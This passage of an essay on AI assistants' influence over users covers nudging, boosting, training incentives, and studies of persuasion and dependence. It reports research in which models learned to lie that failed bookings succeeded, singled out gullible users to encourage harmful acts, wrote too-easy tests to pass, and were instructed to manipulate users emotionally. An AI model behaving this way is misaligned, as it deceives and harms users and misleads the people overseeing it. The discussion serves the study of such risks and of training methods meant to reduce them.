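A question can help someone reach that condition no matter who asks it. Suppose I believe that knowledge is true belief with a good justification. Someone asks whether I know that it is noon if I look, at noon, at a watch that stopped at noon yesterday. If I decide that I don't, I have changed my mind for a reason I can see for myself. Koralus thinks the new view is fully mine, even if the question came from an AI system.

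He also disputes the claim that nudges are inevitable. Wording and order affect some choices, but reliable, sizable effects are harder to find than popular books suggest. He argues that for many choices, many equivalent presentations give roughly the same results, so designers don't have to pick which way to push people. He accepts that some defaults are necessary, because nobody has time to consider everything.

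Koralus's strongest argument for preserving people's judgement is that a nudge relies on its designers' assumptions about the world, which may be wrong or become outdated. For much of the twentieth century, many American and European employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, so they had little reason to think much about it. When employers replaced these schemes, people needed to plan, and Koralus suspects that the old arrangement had left them less able to do so. A default that enrols people in a sensible fund might help now but leave them similarly unprepared if circumstances change again. People who still ask questions about their pensions are more likely to notice when the default no longer suits them.

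Questions can steer people too. Mrs Jones's lawyer could have asked, "Have you thought about jail?" at the end of their conversation and left her to draw the conclusion. Koralus admits that questions can be manipulative and that a tutor's own opinions guide which ones she asks. He therefore requires the assistant to seek the truth itself and to ask questions in order to help the user do the same, which is an ambitious aim for it to have for its users.

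Koralus wants users to own their assistants and draw on sets of questions developed by communities of truth-seekers they have chosen to join, so that no central authority chooses the questions. This makes the user's endorsement part of the proposal, which brings back the problem with endorsement. Bob, once converted, would join a community that asks who is hiding the evidence. Koralus could reply that conspiracy theorists aren't truth-seekers, but someone has to make that judgement, and Bob will disagree.

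### Teaching the skill

Till Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig have defended another way of helping people think, which they call *boosting*. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, whereas a boost gives them a skill they can use in other settings and for their own purposes.

A standard example of a boost comes from medical statistics. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who take a test have a disease. The test detects 90 per cent of the people who have it, but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of those who don't. Many people who test positive would conclude that they are almost certainly ill. A boost would teach them to think in numbers of people rather than percentages. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 people with positive results, or about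 one in eleven, are ill.

An assistant could do this sum whenever a user needed it, or teach him to do it himself. He could then use the method on a newspaper story, an advertisement, or claims that the assistant's own designers make about their product. He also has to take part, so he can refuse by not learning. Both features make it harder to describe a boost as imposing someone else's will.

Boosts also address a worry that Schubert (2015) raises about nudging. He thinks nudges hardly threaten autonomy but risk undermining agency, which he understands as people's ability to shape who they are over time. On his view, someone could endorse every nudge she received and still lose practice at deciding what kind of person to be. Skills that she uses herself protect against that better than good defaults do.

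But learning takes time, and nobody can learn everything. A man who has just received a frightening test result may want the answer rather than a lesson. A successful boost also changes people for longer than most nudges do. Under Kanwal and Tran's limit on total change, a boost that gave someone a lasting taste for checking evidence could reach the limit, while a nudge that affected a single lunch would barely count toward it. Most people would still prefer the boost, which suggests that the amount of change isn't their main objection.

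### A less contested good

Designers who aim only to improve how users reason are still aiming their influence. Patience with long answers is arguably part of reasoning well, so an assistant designed to improve the nurse's reasoning might ask her three thoughtful questions before giving her the dose, which would make it much like the assistant that annoyed her before.

Koralus has a partial answer. He thinks reason requires people to respond only to the questions that arise, not to every question they could consider. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there are lovelier friends at another table. He also wants the assistant to keep the burden on users low. If the nurse would stand by the short answer after any amount of reflection, his assistant can just give it to her. Designers who followed him would still care to some extent how she reached her conclusion, though not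 what it was. If she refused to think about a question that mattered, they would have a reason to try again to get her to consider it.

There is some evidence that this good is less contested than others. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, 49 per cent of respondents asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25 per cent. None of the 1,500 asked for help with meaning in life, although a question about how AI should behave may not have brought it to mind. But respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves. A few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. An assistant that taught people to trust peer review would please some respondents and irritate others.

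People also disagree about how far to question their commitments. Some religious believers hold that certain commitments shouldn't depend on surviving every objection, and some happy couples would rather not examine why they are together. Regular questioning would probably weaken some ways of life more than others. Koralus is open about his preference, describing philosophical practice as a form of human flourishing. In *Self++*, Piumsomboon (2026) proposes a related design for AI combined with virtual and augmented reality. It leaves users to decide which values are right and requires only that they can see, adjust and refuse the system's influence. Piumsomboon is just as open that this design involves value judgments. He notes that Buddhist and Māori traditions understand the self and its autonomy differently from much of Western psychology, and says that "choosing what to make legible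 is itself a normative act".

A designer who aims at good reasoning has still picked a good for users, and a critic can object that nobody asked her to. She can answer this objection better than designers who aim at most other goods. Users who reason well can use that ability to challenge her choices, which they can't easily do with a trained taste for long answers. The endorsement test also depends on good reasoning. If an assistant has weakened a user's judgement, that user's approval of the change counts for little, so anyone who wants to rely on users' approval already has a reason to protect their judgement.

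### Whether nudges already give reasons

Nudging people may not differ so sharply from helping them to reason. Critics and supporters of nudging often agree that nudges bypass reasoning, but disagree about whether this matters. Some philosophers reject the idea that nudges bypass reasoning, arguing that many work because people sensibly take them as recommendations.

Defaults are the clearest case of influence that gives people reasons. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan, the staff may infer that someone who knows about pensions thinks the plan suits most of them. A doctor who finds that a colleague has already ordered a scan has some evidence that the patient needs one. People rely on such signals more when they are tired or busy. This may be reasonable, even if it looks lazy, because they are less able to think the choice through. On this view, a bad default, like bad advice,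 misleads people's reasoning rather than bypassing it, and someone who refuses to provide good defaults is withholding good reasons.

Parmer takes the opposite view, that nudges can undermine a person's ability to reason well. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, also finds a tension between autonomy and even the best nudges, though he says that this doesn't by itself settle which nudges are wrong. Koralus's delivery app example shows why a nudge can be objectionable even if it gives a reason. A dish's popularity is evidence that it tastes good, but the sign made this weak reason so prominent that he forgot the stronger ones and made a choice he wouldn't stand by.

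If people do treat arrangement as advice, the case for choosing at random is weaker. Children who see chips at the front of the counter may suppose that the school thinks chips are a good lunch. If a lottery put them there, the school has in effect recommended something it never considered. Similarly, users may take the first option an assistant lists as its recommendation, even if the order is an accident of training. Designers could correct this by having the assistant say when the order means nothing, or by having it put an option first only when there are grounds to recommend that option for the user's request. Either change would make the assistant more honest without requiring a view about how the user should live.

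## Training a system that influences users without aiming to

A firm that decides not to shape its users' characters still has to score its assistant on something during training. If that score rises whenever users change in a certain way, the firm may sell an assistant that is good at changing them, even though nobody at the firm wanted that. Critics who ask designers to give up the aim of improving people therefore need to know whether anyone can build an assistant without such an aim.

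### Purpose, objective and result

An aim can lie in the designer's purpose, in the training objective (the score that training increases), or in whatever the trained model ends up pursuing.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A firm that did this would presumably want satisfied customers, but the training objective was to collect thumbs-up, and the model learned to lie to get them. In one scenario, users asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant told them about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they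 really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from signs that they were gullible or dependent, although nobody had asked it to look for such people. It encouraged them and gave everyone else normal advice. Language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such encouragement.

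A trained system can also pursue something other than its training objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a system that other researchers had trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin.

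Ward and colleagues propose that, roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act as it does once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. They imagine a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money, and the damage to the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

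This test distinguishes the two assistants that make a nurse more patient. If she would become patient however long the answers were, the assistant trained for patience would no longer have a reason to give long ones, but the assistant trained for accuracy would still give them.

### The arrow that designers can remove

To find out whether an objective gives a system a reason to change people, one can draw a diagram of what affects what. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, do this for a system that chooses posts for a social media user and scores a point for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

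posts → user's opinions → clicks

Suppose the system will show a man two posts. He now clicks on calm posts half the time and on angry posts 40 per cent of the time. Seeing one angry post changes him: he then clicks on the next angry post 90 per cent of the time, and still clicks on calm ones half the time. Two calm posts get 1 click on average and two angry posts get 1.3, so a system trained to maximise clicks will learn to show him the angry ones.

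If he saw the same two angry posts but his opinions had developed as they would have after calm ones, he would click on each angry post only 40 per cent of the time, and the score would fall to 0.8. The change in his opinions therefore contributes to the score, so the system has a control incentive over his opinions.

Let *U*(*a*, *X*(*a*)) be the score when the system takes action *a* and the man's opinions *X* respond to it. The system has a control incentive over *X* if, for every best strategy *a*, some alternative *d* gives *U*(*a*, *X*(*d*)) a different expected value from *U*(*a*, *X*(*a*)).

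Designers don't always need numbers to apply this definition. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable if and only if its arrows lead from the system's action to that variable and on to the score. If there is no such route, designers can rule out the incentive whatever the numbers. Otherwise an incentive is possible, but the diagram can't show whether it exists in a particular case or how strong it is. Designers also have to know which arrows to draw.

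If the arrows lead to the man's opinions but not from there to the score, the system may still change his opinions, but only as a side effect. Carey and colleagues say designers can do little about how posts influence opinions but can remove the arrow from opinions to the score. The diagram illustrates the critics' reply to the inevitability argument. No one can prevent an assistant from influencing its users, but users' opinions affect its score because of the objective someone chose.

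Carey and colleagues suggest removing it by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on what the man was like at the start. Two angry posts now score 0.8 and two calm ones still score 1, so the system has no incentive to make him angry. Everitt and colleagues add that the prediction mustn't include the effect of earlier posts. Designers could do this by training the prediction model to predict how many clicks each post would get if shown alone.

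Even then, one variable can stand in for another. Suppose designers reward the system for exciting people, and the same posts cause both excitement and anger. The system will choose the posts that make the man angry, even if no arrow leads from his anger to the score. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice where such substitutes exist.

### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

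Designers could instead reward a system for giving people good opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reject this because of "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable". They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be delicate. People may not agree on how to rank them, designers might describe even an agreed ranking badly, and it might be wrong to build any ranking into a machine.

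A *path-specific objective* credits an action only with the effects on the score that don't pass through the delicate part, here the user's preferences. Ordinary training scores an action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z* is those preferences, which respond to what the system does. The path-specific objective uses *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)) instead, where *d* is a default action. It scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under the default.

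Under a path-specific objective, the system gains nothing by changing a user, but it also loses no points if he changes a great deal. Kanwal and Tran's limits on change would come closer to trying to keep people as they are. Designers who used a path-specific objective for religious and political beliefs would come close to neutrality of aim, since they wouldn't need to decide which beliefs were best.

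The researchers illustrate the method with a robot that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route takes so much time that it earns only 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a man standing beside a river blocks it. The robot can push him into the river, which earns no points in itself but clears the short route.

With ordinary training, the robot's best strategy is to push him in and take the short way, which earns 10 points. The path-specific objective scores the robot as if he stayed on the path, which is the default. The short way then earns nothing even after a push, so the robot goes the long way round for 1 point.

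A simple penalty would also work here. If the designers took away 11 points for pushing someone into a river, the robot's old strategy would earn −1, and the robot would do better to go round. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt admit this, but their method is for cases where the right penalty would be hard to specify, as it might be for changes in someone's political beliefs.

In a second version, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short way, which he no longer blocks. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because the robot adapts to a change it had no incentive to cause. With the penalty for pushing included, it averages 0.9 points, compared with −1 for the robot that pushes on purpose.

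But the robot also has no incentive to pull him out. Suppose an assistant's designers treated users' beliefs as delicate, and Allan Brooks came to it already convinced of his formula. The assistant would have no incentive to strengthen or weaken his conviction. If its score depended on pleasing him, it could learn to work around his delusion, as the robot makes use of the empty path. Most people would want an assistant to try to help Brooks, and a designer who removes every incentive to influence users' beliefs gives up one way of getting it to do so.

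### The simulated recommender

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried their method on a simulated recommendation system. The simulation comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which is about algorithms that change the people they later have to make predictions about.

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender sees a sample of users and picks an article for each. A user clicks with a probability that depends on her preferences, and each click scores 1. Users who click become more loyal, meaning they appear more often in later samples. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever they have just seen, whether or not they clicked.

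The recommenders are small neural networks that learn from the results of their recommendations. Every ten steps, training also copies the best-scoring recommenders and discards the worst. A recommender can therefore survive because its users have become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues had found that adding an outer layer of learning like this can bring out previously hidden incentives to change users.

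A firm could recreate this kind of selection without noticing. Suppose it trained several versions of an assistant, gave none of them an incentive to change anyone, tried them all on customers for six months, and kept the one customers used most. It would be selecting partly for effects on the customers, however carefully it had designed the training objective.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as a legitimate target, assuming that a service may try to win loyalty by being good. They changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy so that it no longer gave credit for changes in preferences. They tried three defaults for preferences. The first kept them as they were at the start. The second assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article would grow slightly at every step. The third used the preferences people would have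 developed if a recommender had shown them articles at random.

The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 steps. All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though random recommendations worked slightly better. The recommenders stayed about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the researchers had intended. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15 per cent.

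Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moved recommenders between groups of users, did less well. It slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift than before.

The recommenders still influenced people and did their job, but preferences changed less once the score stopped rewarding the change. This supports the critics on one point, that a designer can try to build a system that influences people without aiming to, and that trying can affect what happens to those people. Ivanković and Moles could reply that a designer who has watched the simulation knows what influence will remain, and so controls it. But the recommender no longer has an incentive to produce that influence.

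### Where accidents do harm

The drift slowed but didn't stop. It continued even when the system recommended articles at random, because the researchers had assumed that people grow fonder of whatever they see. It was faster when people kept seeing the same topic, so in this simulation an accurate recommender strengthens people's existing tastes just by showing them topics they already like.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Removing the incentive stops the system from looking for the right spots, but it doesn't protect a box that breaks under ordinary handling.

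They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. That is only a hypothesis, and it may be less true of people who take most of their questions to a single assistant. They also say that stability is hard to prove, because even a long run of harmless accidents doesn't rule out a harmful one later.

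Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give an example of how stability could fail. The articles that most interest a person, given his present view of the world, might also be the ones that would radicalise him. A system that chooses articles only for their present interest would then radicalise him as reliably as one that was trying to. They connect this with a criticism in Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*. If a person's opinions are statistically related to the score, a system may influence them systematically even though it has no incentive to.

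The spread of "delve" was harmless, but Brooks was harmed, and we can't tell from his case whether ChatGPT's training rewarded effects on users' beliefs. If it did, a path-specific objective might have protected him by removing that incentive. It might not have helped if his delusion came only from plausible, friendly answers to his questions.

Designers could add a penalty for harm, but they have to be careful about what triggers it. If an assistant loses points whenever a user becomes deluded, users' beliefs again affect its score, which may give it an incentive to control those beliefs. The assistant might learn to reason with people, but it might also learn to keep them away from exciting subjects or discourage them from telling it what they think.

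Another option is to penalise the answer itself. Trained raters who weren't part of the conversation could mark down any reply that endorsed a false mathematical claim, so the score wouldn't depend on how the reply affected the user. An assistant trained this way could have told Brooks what a competent mathematician would have told him, without any incentive to change his mind. But the raters' standard has to be good enough to catch the answers that do harm.

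### Choosing the default

All of this depends on which default designers choose. The three defaults compared in the simulation differed little, but the choice could matter far more for a real assistant.

Suppose a student uses an assistant to learn French, and its designers treat his knowledge of French as delicate, meaning that the assistant gets no credit for changing it. If training assumes by default that he stays at his present level, the assistant does better by translating everything for him than by giving him exercises that would help him later. If the default is the progress he would have made with a good teacher, training assumes he will need fewer translations later, but the assistant still gains nothing by teaching him. To give it a reason to teach, the designers have to stop treating his French as delicate.

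Deciding what is delicate is easier in teaching French than in teaching history, because a course on the causes of a war will change a student's politics as well as his knowledge. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is "a complicated ethical decision", and they made such a decision when they allowed their recommenders to compete for loyalty. A companion chatbot's designers could say that their chatbot also competes for loyalty, but VanderWeele and Teubner would reply that what the designers call loyalty is dependence.

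The default also builds in a view about how people ought to develop if the assistant doesn't interfere. Random recommendations are a convenient default in a simulation, but a real person without an assistant would be talking to friends, reading newspapers or using a competitor's product, and each of these would change him differently. The researchers say the most principled choice is a default policy that designers trust, which leaves designers to decide what to trust. Designers therefore can't avoid every judgement about how users should turn out, but they can agree on a default without agreeing on a full account of flourishing, just as two doctors can agree on what counts as a normal recovery while disagreeing about the good life.

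There is also a practical obstacle, because nobody can observe how a user would respond to today's answer if he had the opinions he would have formed after a different answer last month. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone can't establish these effects over more than one step. The three could calculate the effects because they had written the simulation. For real users, designers would have to rely on a model of how people change.

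### Language models and short-sighted training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents the closest successor for language models. Its method limits how far into the future training counts rewards, and doesn't try to predict users' preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow from it later, so if an early compliment makes a user easier to please for the rest of a conversation, training can credit the compliment with the later approval.

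MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The researchers use the test from Everitt and colleagues to prove that a system trained this way has a control incentive over the present step but not over later states or rewards. A system with ordinary training can have a control incentive over all of these.

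In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a program and then write the program, rewarding it when the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. When trained with a method called MONA instead, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a set of good tests it hadn't seen.

If MONA were applied to an assistant, each reply could count as a step. MONA would then remove any incentive to win a user over in the first reply in order to benefit in the tenth. Its inventors acknowledge that it can't fix flattery within a single response, so the incentive to flatter him now would remain. In one scenario that Williams and colleagues studied, the assistant could encourage a hesitant user to do something harmful and get better ratings after he had enjoyed it. MONA should in principle remove that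 incentive, because the reward comes later. But the conversations with the therapy chatbot were only one reply long, so MONA would not have protected the gullible 2 per cent.

MONA also doesn't stop designers from having aims for their users. An overseer who wanted people to become more patient could approve of long answers for that reason, and the assistant would learn to give them. But training would no longer reward the assistant for discovering methods that the overseer hadn't thought of or wouldn't approve. The aim would stay with people, and users could in principle question them about it. That would partly answer the complaint about an assistant that keeps trying new methods on a nurse who resists.

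The overseer has to ignore results, which is hard for a company. When the researchers let approval depend on simulated outcomes, the model learned to exploit the approval, and the strategies they were trying to prevent came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the method may turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes. A firm that trained its overseers to approve whatever had kept past customers subscribed would be moving in that direction.

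If training ignores results, a system also won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't understand. In January 2025, the MONA researchers thought the likely loss of performance outweighed the benefit for the systems of the day, and they recommended the method only as something to explore for much more capable ones. Companies have therefore had little reason to adopt it as a protection for users.

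### Checking what the model pursues

Both methods change the training objective, but a trained model may still pursue something else. The MONA paper warns that a model with a "character" from other parts of its training may pursue goals that reinforcement learning never rewarded. A firm that claims its assistant has no aims for its users would need to examine the finished model as well as the training objective.

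Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 using their definition of intention. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. They took the change in advice once help was certain to arrive as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

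Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English. When the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. But GPT-4 may have refused because the name revealed what the text was about. A firm testing whether its assistant aims to shape users' characters would face the same difficulty, because any sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information.

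Standard tests may miss manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on existing tests for flattery and toxic language. They also used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

Finally, a company can give a model an aim after training by writing it into the instructions. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to steer users towards a particular option, keep them talking or make them more dependent. The models tended to turn to emotional control, which weakened users' resistance. Instructions to respect users' autonomy and give complete, objective information tended to reduce the most harmful forms of manipulation. These results may not generalise,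 since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the effect of incentives stated in a prompt varied with the task and the model. But even a developer that removed every incentive to change users from training would still have to control what its business customers tell the assistant to do.

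## How much assistants influence users, and what aiming adds

The simulated recommender kept changing people's tastes even without an incentive to do so, but real people might be harder to change. If an assistant with no aims for its users hardly affected them, a designer could leave users nearly unchanged by building one, and the inevitability argument would matter much less. Ivanković and Moles also need the influence to be predictable, because their reply to the critics covers only designers who, like Carolyn, know roughly what each option will do.

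### Suggested words

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an assistant that suggests words as people type can change their opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. People who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its side, as Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

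Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on 2,582 people. Attitudes on topics including the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons again moved towards the assistant's position. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift after a single writing task at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

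Most participants didn't notice the bias. The researchers warned some people about it beforehand and explained it to others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. Perhaps it is easier to reject a false claim than half a sentence you finish yourself. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly found that labelling a chatbot that took the user's side in personal matters changed what people thought of it but not its effect on them.

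These results count against Mitchell's suggestion that people can overcome such influences if someone prompts them to think. They also suggest a limit to Schmidt's transparency condition. If a firm declared its assistant's slant, users could object to it, but the slant would probably still influence those who kept using the assistant.

The experimenters chose these slants, so their results are evidence about aimed influence. But an accidental slant of the same strength should have about the same effect, because a writer responds to the words on the screen and not to the reason they appeared. The experiments don't show how often assistants have slants that strong by accident. An experimenter can make every suggestion push the same way, while training on a large amount of human writing probably produces a weaker, less consistent slant.

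Accidental slants exist. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) collected Spanish examples from Google's autocomplete, which completed "men need" as "men need to have sexual relations" and also suggested "men suppress their feelings". Such biases come largely from the human-written text the system learned from. Friends who help people write have biases too, but different friends' biases might cancel out. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, warns that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's position.

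Position matters on a screen as it does in Carolyn's cafeteria. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries that stressed either the harms or the benefits of something people disagree about. Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary's stance, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. A search company that shows a summary has to put it somewhere, but it could also show none, as the study did for one group. Carolyn doesn't have that option, since she can't run a cafeteria without food. Some of an assistant's influence is therefore unavoidable only once a firm has decided to offer the feature.

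### A month of conversation

Writing a post takes minutes, whereas many people use assistants every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers told the 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each a topic (personal, non-personal or their own choice) and a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice). At the end they compared the groups' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

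None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to any of these. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but this doesn't show that it harmed them, because people who were already lonely may have wanted to talk to it more.

The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT left people unchanged either. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so comparing the groups would not have revealed an equal rise in loneliness across all of them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which also covers the trial, acknowledges this limitation and adds that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to show. The remaining participants were also unusually persistent, since more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or didn't complete enough of the tasks and surveys.

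In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot for three weeks, while a control group played word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users did report a stronger wish for social contact after one week and after two. The chatbot may have increased their interest in company, or it may have left their need for company unmet.

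A few weeks with a chatbot had no clear effect on the average person's loneliness, but the MIT and OpenAI trial did show a change in whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report the answers the same 981 people gave at the start and end of the month. Participants answered separately about AI and about humans, so they could choose both.

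| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The open-ended group is closest to ordinary use. Nobody told its members to discuss their feelings, and only about a tenth of their conversations were mainly about emotional support. Their willingness to confide in AI still rose by almost ten points, while the non-personal group's hardly changed. Only people assigned to personal topics showed a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group did.

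This is the best evidence here that ordinary use can substantially affect what people want, but it has weaknesses. The groups differed at the start, although the analysis adjusts for that, and Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whom they called. Most participants would still choose a human. A company that profits from use might also welcome the change, so it may not have been wholly a side effect of ChatGPT's design.

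The team's shorter experiments are clearer on that last point. People spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience by text to either an AI or a stranger. The team told both the AI and the stranger to be supportive and empathetic, and did not tell the AI to recruit users. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The AI had this effect even on people who had originally asked for a human.

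Some of this is just learning. People who had doubted that an AI could be supportive tried one and revised their opinion, so it would be odd to say that the AI had overridden their judgement. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants to aim at flourishing. VanderWeele and Teubner's list includes both happiness and relationships, and an assistant that aims to comfort people may make them less inclined to seek comfort from one another. Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants should also encourage users in emotional conversations to contact other people, which would mean adding a second aim to correct a side effect of the first.

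### Training for persuasion

Ivanković and Moles hold that aiming influence need not make it stronger. Experiments on political persuasion test this more directly than most experiments do, because some of them compare models with and without training to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. They told the model to persuade the person of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. Averaged across experimental conditions, they moved 9.4 points further towards the assigned position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

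The researchers then used two methods to train some models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasiveness. In the other method, the assistant wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

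So aiming made the influence stronger, but ordinary development seems to have mattered at least as much. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. They believed the two differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. When instructed to persuade, the later release moved people 3.5 points further than the earlier one. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that training, but if it wasn't trying to make the model more persuasive, an accidental change had a larger effect than the researchers' deliberate attempts.

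Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. Picking the most persuasive reply lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the share was 12.5 points lower for the later GPT-4o than for the earlier one. The most effective instruction for persuasion was to provide facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions.

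The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't any more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the idea that inaccuracy is a by-product. A model that packs a conversation with facts may run out of accurate ones. In that case, its designer would have aimed at persuasion and produced false claims unintentionally.

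### Against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters, professional canvassers and random members of the public. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated conversation with ChatGPT, AI moved people's views about 13 points further, debaters 8.3, canvassers 6.9 and members of the public 4.7.

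The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by about four points and it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had written almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at telling when a claim was false.

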